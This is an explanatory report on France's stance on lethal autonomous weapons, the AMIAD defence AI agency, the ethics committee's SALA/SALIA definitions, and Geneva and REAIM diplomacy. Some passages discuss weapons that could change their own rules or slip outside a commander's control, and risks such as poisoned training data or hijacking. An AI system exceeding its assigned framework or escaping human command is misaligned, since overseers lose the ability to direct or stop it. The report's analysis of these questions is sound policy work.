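# France's position on lethal autonomous weapons and the ethics of its military AI agency, AMIAD

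## What is AMIAD, and who sets the ethical limits on its work?

AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense) is the French defence ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. It writes AI software for the armed forces, commissions more from companies and advises the rest of the ministry. Some of its work is routine, such as a chatbot for ministry staff, but it has also worked with the army on defences against drones and runs a programme of autonomous robots that operate in packs. These military projects raise the question of how much of a decision to kill a state may leave to a machine.

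France officially refuses to build, use or export fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it permits weapons that carry out lethal functions within limits a commander has set. AMIAD works under this rule but did not write it. Ministers announced the refusal five years before the agency existed, and an advisory committee later worked out the details. Both relied on much older law.

### The agency

The government created AMIAD by a decree that took effect on 1 May 2024, and placed it directly under the minister. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024) sets out the arrangement. AMIAD's director reports to an executive committee that the minister chairs. The chief of the defence staff, the head of the arms procurement agency (the DGA), the secretary-general for administration and the ministry's digital director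 have permanent seats on it. The committee decides the ministry's AI strategy, and AMIAD carries out the parts assigned to it.

Under the same instruction, AMIAD's technical teams produce or commission AI services, provide expertise to the forces and to arms programmes, and label or certify defence AI products. The agency partly assesses its own work, since one of its cells checks whether the products it delivers conform to requirements. The same cell organises the method for testing outsiders' products. Most of the staff work at Bruz, near Rennes. AMIAD also has a research group on the École polytechnique campus in Palaiseau and an office in Paris.

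AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, is an engineer who came from Google DeepMind. He was still director in October 2026 and was helping to win allied support for an international defence AI centre in Rennes, according to La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026). The ministry announced the centre in November and plans to open it in summer 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) explains that the centre will work on shared methods for evaluating military AI, while AMIAD will continue to build and deploy systems for French forces.

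The fullest public account of the agency is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), which records Rondepierre's answers to the lower house's defence commission on 29 January 2025. He sorted AMIAD's work into three kinds: "organic" AI for running the ministry like any large organisation, AI that helps staffs understand and conduct operations, and AI embedded in real-time systems such as missiles and avionics. He said the agency had 105 people on 1 January 2025 and aimed for 300 in 2026, about a tenth of them military. ActuIA, a French AI news site, put the agency's budget at 300 million euros around the same time.

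AMIAD's budget is a small part of what France spends on military AI. Rondepierre told deputies that the minister had announced 1.8 billion euros, and that the ministry had chosen not to route all of it through AMIAD. Many programmes, including the future combat drone, remain under the DGA, outside Rondepierre's control. Any ethical practice specific to AMIAD would therefore leave much of French military AI unaffected, although the agency's software may be used in programmes it does not fund. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA is reviewing its contract clauses to require weapons makers to deliver systems open to AI from start-ups and AMIAD.

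AMIAD's best-known partner is Mistral AI, the French developer of large language models. Rondepierre and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and scientific director, signed a memorandum of understanding at the opening of the Palaiseau research site. According to ActuIA, the partnership involves joint research on subjects such as multimodal models, robotics and embedded systems, and turning some of the results into products for the armed forces. Rondepierre said he chose Mistral for its French roots and international standing. He also told deputies that he was not turning the company into a defence contractor, since too much specialisation would pull it away from its main business. Even so, Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, listed drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit, Pendragon, among the uses of the work.

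### From a speech in 2019 to an agency in 2024

The policy began on 5 April 2019, when Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, presented a defence AI strategy in a speech at Saclay, south of Paris. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (2019), she promised 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025 and a coordinating team of about ten experts, who would draw on a network of 200 specialists by 2023. About half of the specialists were to work at Bruz, where AMIAD now has its headquarters.

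Parly said in the speech that some people worried about "killer robots", which she described as weapons able to act without any human supervision, change the framework of their mission or even give themselves new missions. She said that no such weapon existed on any battlefield and that France would deploy none. She repeated the pledge that December in an English-language column, *France's armed forces minister*, writing that "Terminator will never march down the Champs-Elysées on Bastille Day" (Parly, 2019).

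Parly gave two reasons for the promise: such weapons were contrary to French principles, and they were of no operational interest to a state whose forces obey international law. The second reason makes the promise a smaller concession than it sounds, because France was giving up something its armed forces did not want. She set three principles for the technology she did want: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command.

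She also wanted the international debate to stay in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where France had raised the subject in 2013. States discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva and decide by consensus. The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have been a second forum since 2023.

In September 2019 the Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* turned the speech into a programme. The task force wrote that France did not envisage developing fully autonomous systems that wholly escape human control in defining and carrying out their mission. It also called the French position in Geneva "realistic" and argued that a preventive ban would not address the legal and ethical problems. France has refused these weapons and opposed a ban on them from the start, though the two positions may look inconsistent.

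After the invasion of Ukraine made military AI more urgent, a ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024 set a new AI strategy for the whole ministry. Sébastien Lecornu, by then the minister, presented it on 8 March and announced AMIAD the same day. The ministry had launched nearly 400 AI projects since 2018 but had difficulty getting them into soldiers' hands. In the Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* (2024), Rondepierre said that AMIAD's job was not to "evangelise" but to help transform the forces: "it is about equipping ourselves to win the war".

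### The law

The firmest limits on AMIAD are the laws that bind the rest of the French state. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the Ministère des Armées, reviewed them in 2025 in the ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. It began with the constitution, which commits the Republic to the rules of public international law and forbids wars of conquest. The committee wrote that in armed conflict, only humanitarian law and French legislation govern military operations and weapons, and that the same framework applies to AI.

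International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. Debates about autonomous weapons often involve these three rules because applying them requires judgement about a particular place and moment. French criminal law punishes war crimes, so a soldier who breaks these rules can be tried in a French court.

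The chain of command sets further limits within those set by law. Political authorities approve the rules of engagement, and commanders answer for how their units apply them. Emmanuel Chiva, who headed the DGA when AMIAD was new, applied this principle to machines in the 2024 Ministère des Armées article, saying that AI has no right to define or modify the mission a human has given it.

Weapons also undergo a separate legal review before they reach the field. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out its own review, with no outside examiner. France reviews a weapon during preparation, production and service, and again when new technology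 changes the weapon's functions enough to put the earlier opinion in doubt. This last rule is important for software because it changes often. Parly promised in 2019 to strengthen the procedure, and the committee has since asked for a full review whenever AI is added to a system that the forces use, particularly for identifying or classifying targets or opening fire.

An Article 36 review determines whether a weapon is lawful, but not whether France ought to have it. Much of what France calls its ethical position concerns that second question, where the rules are easier to change. Ministerial instructions, such as the 2024 strategy, bind the ministry's officials, but a minister can replace them without a vote in parliament. Parly's refusal of fully autonomous weapons appeared first in a speech and then in a strategy paper, neither of which is a statute.

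The EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of June 2024, excludes systems for military, defence or national security purposes because these matters are the responsibility of the member states. At the 2025 hearing, the deputy Catherine Rimbert mistakenly complained that the EU was banning autonomous AI drones. Rondepierre replied, subject to checking, that defence has an exemption. The ethics committee agrees with the exclusion, and warned the ministry that applying civilian standards to its administrative AI could later hinder operations.

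### The Defence Ethics Committee

A committee with that outlook is clearly not an outside watchdog. Parly chose its 18 members in December 2019 and launched it on 10 January 2020, with Bernard Pêcheur as its first president and General Henri Bentégeat as vice-president. In *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, Parly (2020) listed the members' fields as strategy, the hard sciences, sociology, philosophy, history, medicine and military operations. The members have security clearances, which let them see information that an academic critic cannot but also limit what they can repeat.

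The minister, the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA and the secretary-general for administration can each refer questions to the committee, which can also take up subjects on its own initiative. Parly told the members that she expected real freedom of tone and thought. The Ministère des Armées task force had specified in 2019 that the committee's opinions would be advisory, and public unless secrecy prevented it. In its 2025 opinion, the committee accordingly left it to "the responsible authorities" to decide whether to deploy and use a given technology. A minister could ignore its advice without breaking any rule, though publication would make the disagreement awkward.

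The minister, Parly, gave the committee its central commitment when she asked it to study autonomous weapons. She first repeated that France would never entrust a decision of life or death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. The members were still free to say where that limit lay and why. Parly then explained that the ministry had to take hold of the debate so that it could respond thoughtfully to "attacks" on military AI, by which she seems to have meant criticism in Europe and abroad.

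### Ethics inside AMIAD

AMIAD's founding instruction, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées, gives the agency a legal and ethics cell but no ethics board of its own. The cell is a support function, alongside finance and human resources. It assists with purchasing, recruitment and partnerships, leads legal and ethical thinking about AI across the ministry with the legal affairs directorate, and supports the agency's management committee in its decisions. The instruction gives it no veto over projects. Neither the instruction nor the director's testimony mentions an ethics charter or a published review procedure specific to AMIAD.

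When deputies questioned him in the Assemblée nationale, Rondepierre said that AMIAD does not draw up the ministry's AI ethics. He said it works with the ethics committee, which had visited the agency the year before, and designs tools with the forces that will use them, so that questions of use and command come up during development. He thought nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders could not control. Asked whether the committee was enough, given the speed of change, he said that it was perhaps not for him to judge. He offered to show deputies concrete proof that AMIAD had followed the ethical approach for any system they asked about. That proof would be useful, but deputies would need to know which system to ask about.

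He said of killer robots, "We do not develop this kind of technology", but added that AMIAD has to think about it because adversaries may use it. The agency gives technical advice on regulation and leaves the negotiating to others. He personally was not sure that more regulation was needed, but thought any new rules should govern how the technology is used, as the AI Act does for civilian AI. He did not think AI undermined the legality review, although it did change the kind of evidence a reviewer needs.

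Rondepierre's confidence about control is harder to accept. He called it illusory to think that these technologies escape their makers' control, and said that the engineers know "very exactly" what their systems will do. The Ministère des Armées task force was much less sure in 2019, when it warned that neural networks could give opaque results, make gross errors and be fooled by changes to a few pixels. The technology has improved since then, but he gave the deputies no test results to show that these problems had gone away.

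Rondepierre was more careful about speed. The deputy Catherine Hervieu raised reports that Israeli operators had looked only very briefly at AI-suggested targets before ordering strikes. He declined to comment on current events, but conceded that one purpose of military AI is to shorten the loop in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and that humans can no longer keep up if that loop shrinks towards zero. He said that people choose, when they design and use the tools, whether it shrinks that far.

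Rondepierre described the jamming of drones as almost permanent in Ukraine. A commander can approve each decision to fire only while the radio link holds. The alternative, he said, is to give the machine a clear order in advance that sets the conditions under which it may fire and how it must behave. The human decision is then made before the strike, and nobody can revise it once the link is lost. Rondepierre regarded giving such an order as a way of exercising command, and said he would have failed in his mission if AMIAD did not give commanders the means to take that responsibility.

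## Which autonomous weapons has France renounced, and which does it still allow?

France has renounced lethal weapons that could rewrite their own rules, but not those that find and attack targets by themselves within limits set by a commander. This distinction comes from the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* of 29 April 2021, which contains six principles and 25 guidelines. The government had already refused "killer robots" when it asked for the opinion, so much of the committee's work was to define them.

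### The two definitions

France has renounced the SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*), or LAWS in the committee's English text. This is a lethal system programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a fixed framework of use. It can also compute decisions and act on them when no human commander has assessed the situation.

France still allows the partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS), called SALIA in French (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*). Commanders can assign it critical functions, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. They must first assess the situation, and they set limits of time and space and other conditions under their own responsibility. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or design features that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep commanders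 from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.

Engaging a target means attacking it, so a SALIA may fire without anyone approving that particular shot. A human commander makes the decision earlier, when assigning the task.

Simpler machines count as automated weapons. A mine that explodes when it detects a warship, for example, has one main sensor and one reaction. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, wrote in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that an automated weapon always reacts in the same way to the same stimulus, whereas an autonomous one can adjust when its surroundings change. The committee left remotely piloted drones and decision-support software out of its study but included cyber weapons that could kill, for instance in an attack on a hospital or a power plant.

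The Defence Ethics Committee distrusted the word "autonomous". In philosophy, it means setting one's own rules, which the committee thought no machine does. In robotics, it means computing and carrying out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, within requirements that people have specified. The committee adopted the robotics meaning and added that people write all of a machine's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". This addition makes the two categories harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest.

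### Why the committee rejected SALA

The committee called the government's refusal of lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA) "unquestionably sound", partly because a SALA would break the chain of command. No superior could direct it once it was operating outside its set framework. It would also conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces. Under Articles 15, 20 and 21 of the constitution, military leaders answer for the use of force under the authority of the president and the government, and a weapon that chose its own mission would remove part of that authority.

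The third reason was humanitarian law, since nobody could guarantee that a SALA would comply with it. The committee gave the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Not all soldiers resolve that dilemma the same way, and the right decision depends on context, the rules of engagement and subtle cues from the surroundings. The last reason was military ethics. French soldiers commit themselves to honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity, and the committee feared that letting a machine decide to fire could cause an "identity crisis" in the forces.

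The arguments from command and the constitution are the strongest, but they succeed almost by definition, since a SALA is defined as a weapon that can escape its commander's control. The other two arguments also apply, to a lesser degree, to the weapons France allows. A SALIA that classifies people in a combat zone could encounter the same armed adolescent, and it too opens fire. The committee seems to have seen this, because it wrote later in the opinion that it was fair to ask whether anyone may assign targeting and opening fire to a SALIA. It left the answer to a risk analysis for each function.

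The committee extended the refusal to manufacturing and exporting SALA, but not to research. It wanted research to continue so that France could keep up scientifically, counter enemies who develop SALA, and defend French troops and civilians if an enemy uses them. The committee thought that terrorist groups and some states might well acquire such weapons. It also wanted strict controls on the research to prevent a gradual drift towards weapons that escape human control. This drift is a real danger because engineers testing a defence against a SALA may need to build something close to one.

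### The case for SALIA, and its conditions

The committee grouped the benefits of SALIA under five words beginning with P:

- **Performance:** they can react faster than people to hypersonic missiles or a swarm of small armed drones.
- **Pertinence:** they can process masses of sensor data and help forces get through heavily defended areas.
- **Precision:** they could take more factors into account when identifying a target and estimating harm to civilians.
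- **Protection:** they can keep soldiers away from improvised bombs and contaminated ground.
- **Permanence:** they can stay in an area for longer than a human crew.

Many of these were forecasts in 2021, and the committee supplied no trial results for them.

Its list of risks is at least as detailed. Local people, the French public or soldiers might find the weapons illegitimate. Machine-learning software may give results that nobody can explain, and an enemy could poison its training data or take control of the weapon. Operators may trust the machine blindly, or lose the confidence to take over from it. Faster action could lead to escalation. Leaders might be tempted to use force when it is not fully justified, because they would not be risking their own soldiers' lives.

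The committee therefore set five conditions, the "5 Cs", for designing or using a SALIA. Command requires a clear chain of responsibility. Risk control requires analysis, validation and feedback from operations. Compliance means legal review throughout the weapon's life. Competence means training at every level, from operators to strategic leaders. Confidence depends on technically qualifying the automated critical functions and keeping national control of the hardware and software.

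Several of the guidelines apply these conditions to missions. Under guideline 6, commanders must set a framework each time they use the weapon, covering the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon should never be able to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Under guideline 5, only the chain of command may change targets during a mission or cancel the mission, and commanders must evaluate the consequences of lethal actions.

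Under Guideline 7, if the original framework no longer suits the situation in an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve a new one. Guideline 8 bars one SALIA from giving another a mission outside the initial framework without the same approval, which would matter for armed robots operating in packs.

The committee was less firm about learning. In Guideline 9, it asks only that the ministry clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may keep learning during a mission to compute new tasks. In the accompanying text, it recommends keeping machine learning offline, so that people control the data and the changes to the system, but accepts that a SALIA may carry learning software "capable of changing their own or another PALWS' rules during a mission". Both kinds of weapon may therefore change their rules, and they differ in whether the changes can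 go beyond the framework.

Guideline 17 calls for mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The committee also suggested constant communication, location tracking, a command to abort or return to base, orders confirmed by two separate means, and self-destruction if the link fails.

### A munition that loses its radio link

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the definition. A commander assesses an area and launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its software recognises only air-defence vehicles, and it may attack them only inside a five-kilometre square and for 30 minutes. Jamming cuts the radio link after ten minutes. Ten minutes later, the munition recognises an air-defence vehicle inside the square and destroys it.

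Under the committee's definitions, this munition is a SALIA if it has adequate safeguards, perhaps a timer that destroys it when the 30 minutes end. The commander assessed the situation and set the limits, and the munition stayed within them. Without any safeguards, it would not be a SALIA, but it would not be a SALA either, since it cannot change its rules. The committee's conditions would clearly rule out such a weapon, although the committee has no name for it.

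Two deputies, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), used a broader definition in their parliamentary report, *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*. They defined SALA as weapons able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. A battlefield with moving vehicles is surely a changing environment, so the munition is a SALA under this definition. They took the definition from Jeangène Vilmer, who called it commonly accepted internationally. A year after the report, he sat on the committee that adopted the narrower definition.

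But the same deputies used a six-level scale, from L0 for a fully remote-controlled weapon to L5 for one without human supervision, and said that only L5 was a SALA. A supervisor can switch off a weapon at L4, but at L5 people can stop it only by destroying it. The munition began its flight at L4, but once the link failed nobody could recall it, which matches the scale's description of L5. The deputies did not discuss whether jamming can move a weapon up a level.

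The armed forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE, covers this case in its scale of autonomy, which the Defence Ethics Committee reprinted in an appendix. The scale runs from remotely operated through supervised and semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous system carries out its tasks without human intervention but cannot change its programming, rules or mission. If it unintentionally loses its link, it must strictly follow the last framework that command gave it, which may mean returning or going into standby. The munition is therefore semi-autonomous, and its strike was within the rule.

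The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after activation. The munition meets this definition, and would have met it even if the link had held and the operator had only watched. According to the appendix, a weapon that the Red Cross calls autonomous could be semi-autonomous in French doctrine, and the difference matters for describing some weapons already in service.

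One such weapon is the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Once switched on, it detects, classifies and fires at targets without human intervention.

| Definition | Munition after losing its link | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ethics Committee | SALIA, if it has adequate safeguards | Apparently a SALIA |
| de Ganay and Gouttefarde, in words | SALA | Automated |
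| de Ganay and Gouttefarde, six-level scale | Designed as L4, in effect L5 | Not placed on the scale |
| Joint doctrine centre | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, on the wording |
| Red Cross | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |

The committee discussed the Phalanx among the risks of SALIA but did not formally classify it. It was concerned about who would be responsible if the gun shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that place, whether that person knew the error was possible, and whether its designers had documented the risk. De Ganay and Gouttefarde considered the Phalanx merely automated, because it always responds in the same way to a known threat and cannot adapt. France allows the gun under either classification, but the committee's conditions for SALIA would not apply to it if it is merely automated.

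To turn the munition into a SALA, engineers would have to make it able to rewrite its own task, though it would count as a SALA even if it never did so. For example, it might be able to enlarge the square when the vehicles drive out of it, or add fuel trucks to its targets after learning that they travel with air-defence units.

If the munition mistook a school bus for an air-defence vehicle, it would still be a SALIA, because it would have followed its rules. Humanitarian law has to deal with that danger, since the French distinction does not. The committee also did not say how large a zone may be or how long a mission may last. Children could enter the square after the link fails, when the commander's assessment is already out of date. A larger area or a longer flight makes that more likely, but France would still allow the weapon.

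### Has France renounced a weapon nobody wants?

Human Rights Watch and the Observatoire des armements, a French disarmament group, object that it has. The facts found by the parliamentary inquiry largely support them. De Ganay and Gouttefarde concluded that a fully autonomous lethal weapon had no operational value for the forces. One expert told them that no military leader would accept a machine whose objectives he could not set. Specialists could imagine only terrorists using such a weapon, or a retreating army leaving it behind to slow its enemy, like a minefield. The deputies thought the essential question was the use of relatively autonomous weapons, which could give an army strategic superiority.

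The Defence Ethics Committee reported in a footnote that some experts consider a machine able to "modify its own programming" an oxymoron, since a human must have programmed that ability. If they are right, no weapon could fall into the category France has renounced. The committee's own definition mostly avoids this problem because it describes a system that people have *programmed* to change its own rules. Software that learns during a mission could fit that description.

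Paragraph 55 of the opinion is harder to defend. In it, the committee declined to rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications, including the limits on where and when it carries out its mission, would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to command. Guidelines 6 and 7 suggest that the chain of command would have to approve each override. But the paragraph does not require approval at the time, and a munition whose communications were jammed could not receive it. A commander might instead authorise the munition in advance to leave its zone under certain conditions. Its makers could then describe the wider zone as its real framework and classify the weapon as a SALIA.

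The committee concluded from these exceptional cases that the distinction must rest on safeguards, such as technical certification and design features that prevent misuse. Under its fifth principle, the distinction cannot depend solely on people using the weapon properly. That is sensible, but it means that classifying a weapon requires more than a description of it. One also needs to know what its software can do and how well its safeguards work.

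Jeangène Vilmer raised the critics' objection himself and called it "a legitimate concern". He replied that the committee had not intended to legitimise any category of weapon. He argued that people tend to treat autonomy as all or nothing, whereas armies will introduce it gradually. In his view, separating the extreme case lets the debate focus on SALIA, whose legitimacy depends on meeting the committee's criteria. FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, has likewise argued that a debate focused largely on SALA should widen to other systems.

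This reply is partly right. The opinion spends far more space on the conditions for SALIA than on the refusal of SALA, and all 25 guidelines together would constrain the ministry if it followed them. But the committee did give SALIA some legitimacy, whatever its members intended. It headed one part of the opinion "systems that may prove necessary and legitimate in certain circumstances", and in its sixth principle it asks that no future ban on SALA, in French or international law, extend to SALIA. The critics are right that the renunciation by itself restricts France little, since any restraint comes from the conditions, which are only advisory.

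### How the ministry responded

The ministry first said it would study the opinion carefully. According to ActuIA, it also condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework initially set. That description was very close to the committee's definition of a SALA.

The minister responded on 10 May 2021 in a speech at the Creil air base, *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (Parly, 2021). She said that the committee's conclusions supported the position France had held for several years, and repeated her "no" to killer robots. She did not go through the guidelines or say which ones the ministry would adopt. She said that having an independent committee let the ministry "free up" research and explore everything AI offers without crossing its red lines.

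The ministry has not always used the committee's categories since. The deputy Caroline Colombier (2022), in *Position de la France sur les drones « suicide »*, asked for its ethical position on drones that crash into their targets. In February 2023 the ministry replied that the forces were interested in "remotely operated munitions" such as the American Switchblade, and that the defence innovation agency had invited companies to propose cheap ones. It said these were not SALA because the operator still decided on the strike, but did not mention SALIA.

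That test is stricter than the committee's. In the hypothetical case, no operator decided on the strike at the time the munition made it, so under the ministry's answer the munition would seem to be a weapon France refuses. Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, was closer to the committee's view when he treated an order given in advance as an exercise of command. It would help if the ministry said which test applies to a jammed weapon.

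The committee's first guideline is to review the opinion regularly and update it whenever technology or doctrine requires. In September 2025, the deputy Michèle Tabarot, in *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*, asked the government what international rules it would support. In its March 2026 reply, the ministry still relied on the SALA/SALIA distinction. It cited the 2021 opinion and the committee's separate 2025 opinion on military AI, but mentioned no revision of the definitions, which the committee had written nearly five years earlier.

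In a declaration of 10 November 2026, France's national human rights commission, CNCDH (2026), called for binding international rules on "autonomous weapon systems", a term that omits the word "lethal".

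## What has France argued for in international talks on military AI?

Since 2013 France has argued for international rules on autonomous weapons that the main military powers could accept. It first proposed a political declaration, and by 2025 it was ready to negotiate an international instrument. Its view of what to prohibit has changed much less. It would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons.

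### From a new agenda item to 11 principles

France chaired the annual meeting of CCW states in 2013 and proposed the first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. Its disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, then chaired an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. French politicians still disagree about who deserves credit for the talks. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records a foreign affairs commission debate on 15 July in which the deputy Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq called them a French initiative, while Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green, credited campaigners, researchers and Austria. Campaigners had warned about these weapons before France acted, but only a state could propose a mandate.

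The CCW dates from 1980 and covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy who wants a treaty, reviewed the talks for parliament in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026). He explained that no protocol yet covers lethal autonomous weapons.

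In 2016 France told the other states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that a lethal autonomous weapon would have no communication or control link with the military chain of command, and that no such weapon existed. At the end of that year, the states created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. France's Defence Ethics Committee later changed the definition, but it still rejected only an extreme case.

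When the group first met, in November 2017, some states wanted a ban and others wanted no new rules. France and Germany proposed a political declaration with no legal force. In it, states would affirm that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct could follow, and a committee of technical experts would keep governments informed as the technology developed.

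The CCW states agreed on something similar in November 2019, when they endorsed 11 guiding principles by consensus. The first is that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Under others, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command. The expert group had agreed ten of the principles in 2018. The one it added in 2019 is that people and machines should interact in a way that ensures forces comply with the law.

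Under other principles, states should review whether new weapons are legal, assess and reduce risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider whether the technology could help forces obey the law, and avoid describing machines as if they were human. The last two principles protect peaceful uses of the technology and name the CCW as an appropriate place for the debate.

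The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much human control is enough, which is probably why both Russia and the United States could accept them. Pribetich told the foreign affairs commission that France had contributed greatly to the group's progress. He regarded the principles as a basis for a future binding instrument, but in 2019 they were close to what France had originally wanted.

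### The two-tier approach

In 2021 France and Germany proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two groups. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in a July 2022 paper. The seven states would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would allow other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, but regulate them so that people keep enough control to comply with humanitarian law.

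This division roughly matches France's distinction between SALA and SALIA, so France was proposing its own policy as an international rule. It had dropped its earlier opposition to a ban, but the ban it now proposed applied to weapons it had already renounced.

The Red Cross also wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, but it would ban more of them than France would. It calls for prohibiting those that behave unpredictably and those that target people, according to *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) in the Luxembourg newspaper Le Quotidien. For example, the Red Cross would ban a drone that seeks out enemy soldiers inside a zone that a commander has set, because it targets people, whereas France would regulate it. Governments that support a two-tier treaty can therefore still disagree about which weapons it should ban.

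### Closer to negotiations in Geneva

In 2023 the CCW states asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair collected the results in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. Pribetich considered the version of 12 May 2025 a substantial basis for discussing prohibitions, regulations and controls. Its working definition covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition includes many SALIA, so the rules under discussion also concerned weapons that France wants to keep.

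In August 2025 France co-sponsored a working paper on the "human element", the part people must play when forces use lethal autonomous weapons. This subject was perhaps more promising than definitions. Yann Hwang, who had represented France in the expert group, told Pribetich that technical definitions of autonomy were one of the things blocking the talks.

That September, France and 41 other states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. This was France's clearest move since 2017, when it proposed a declaration as an alternative to treaty talks, but being ready to negotiate did not commit it to a binding result. The expert group revised the text again in June 2026 and produced the final version in September.

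The CCW's seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from a French foreign policy institute, described the choice as whether to open negotiations after more than a decade of discussion. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, before states had adopted an agenda, and delegations had to continue informally.

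According to Le Quotidien, the 128 member states agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had refused the word "negotiate". Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

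Thöni said the coming talks would have to specify which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which states could regulate. France had promoted this division since 2021. It had also asked for the expert group's work to continue after 2026, so the outcome was close to what it had requested, though weaker than the negotiations it had said it was ready for. It is unclear what French delegates argued for in the final hours. Much of the bargaining took place in private, at one point among 15 delegates in a stairwell.

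### The REAIM summits

The Geneva talks concern weapons, which leaves out much of military AI, such as software that suggests targets or plans operations. The REAIM summits cover this wider field. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The closing statement was not legally binding, according to the IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Its signatories committed to developing and using military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security.

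About 60 states endorsed that text, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only about 35 states signed at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did.

France appears to have endorsed all three texts. It hosted none of the summits, and whether it helped draft the texts is unclear. It also signed a separate declaration on military AI that the United States drafted after the Hague summit. That declaration is also non-binding. It had 31 signatories when Vice President Harris announced the list in London in 2023, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. Russia and China had not signed.

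These texts require little new from France, since they repeat legal obligations it already accepts. They help France more by getting other military powers to accept the same principles, so the loss of US and Chinese support by 2026 is a serious setback.

### Two texts from the Paris summit

France had more influence over the agenda when it hosted the AI Action Summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. But the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens with a note limiting it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that China was among the 58 signatories and the United States and the United Kingdom were not.

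France dealt with weapons in a second text, the Paris Declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems, dated 11 February. Deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise quoted its main commitments in an amendment asking parliament to cite the declaration in a resolution (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° AE2*). The signatories promise never to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control. According to France's own summary, this promise covers only weapons that are also outside a responsible chain of command. The signatories also promise that humans will remain responsible for developing, deploying and using military AI.

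Pribetich told the foreign affairs commission that the declaration also reaffirms that responsibility can never pass to machines. All CCW states had already accepted that in 2019, and the declaration's main promise uses the language of the 2022 two-tier paper. The declaration therefore added little new, but it associated more governments with the French formula.

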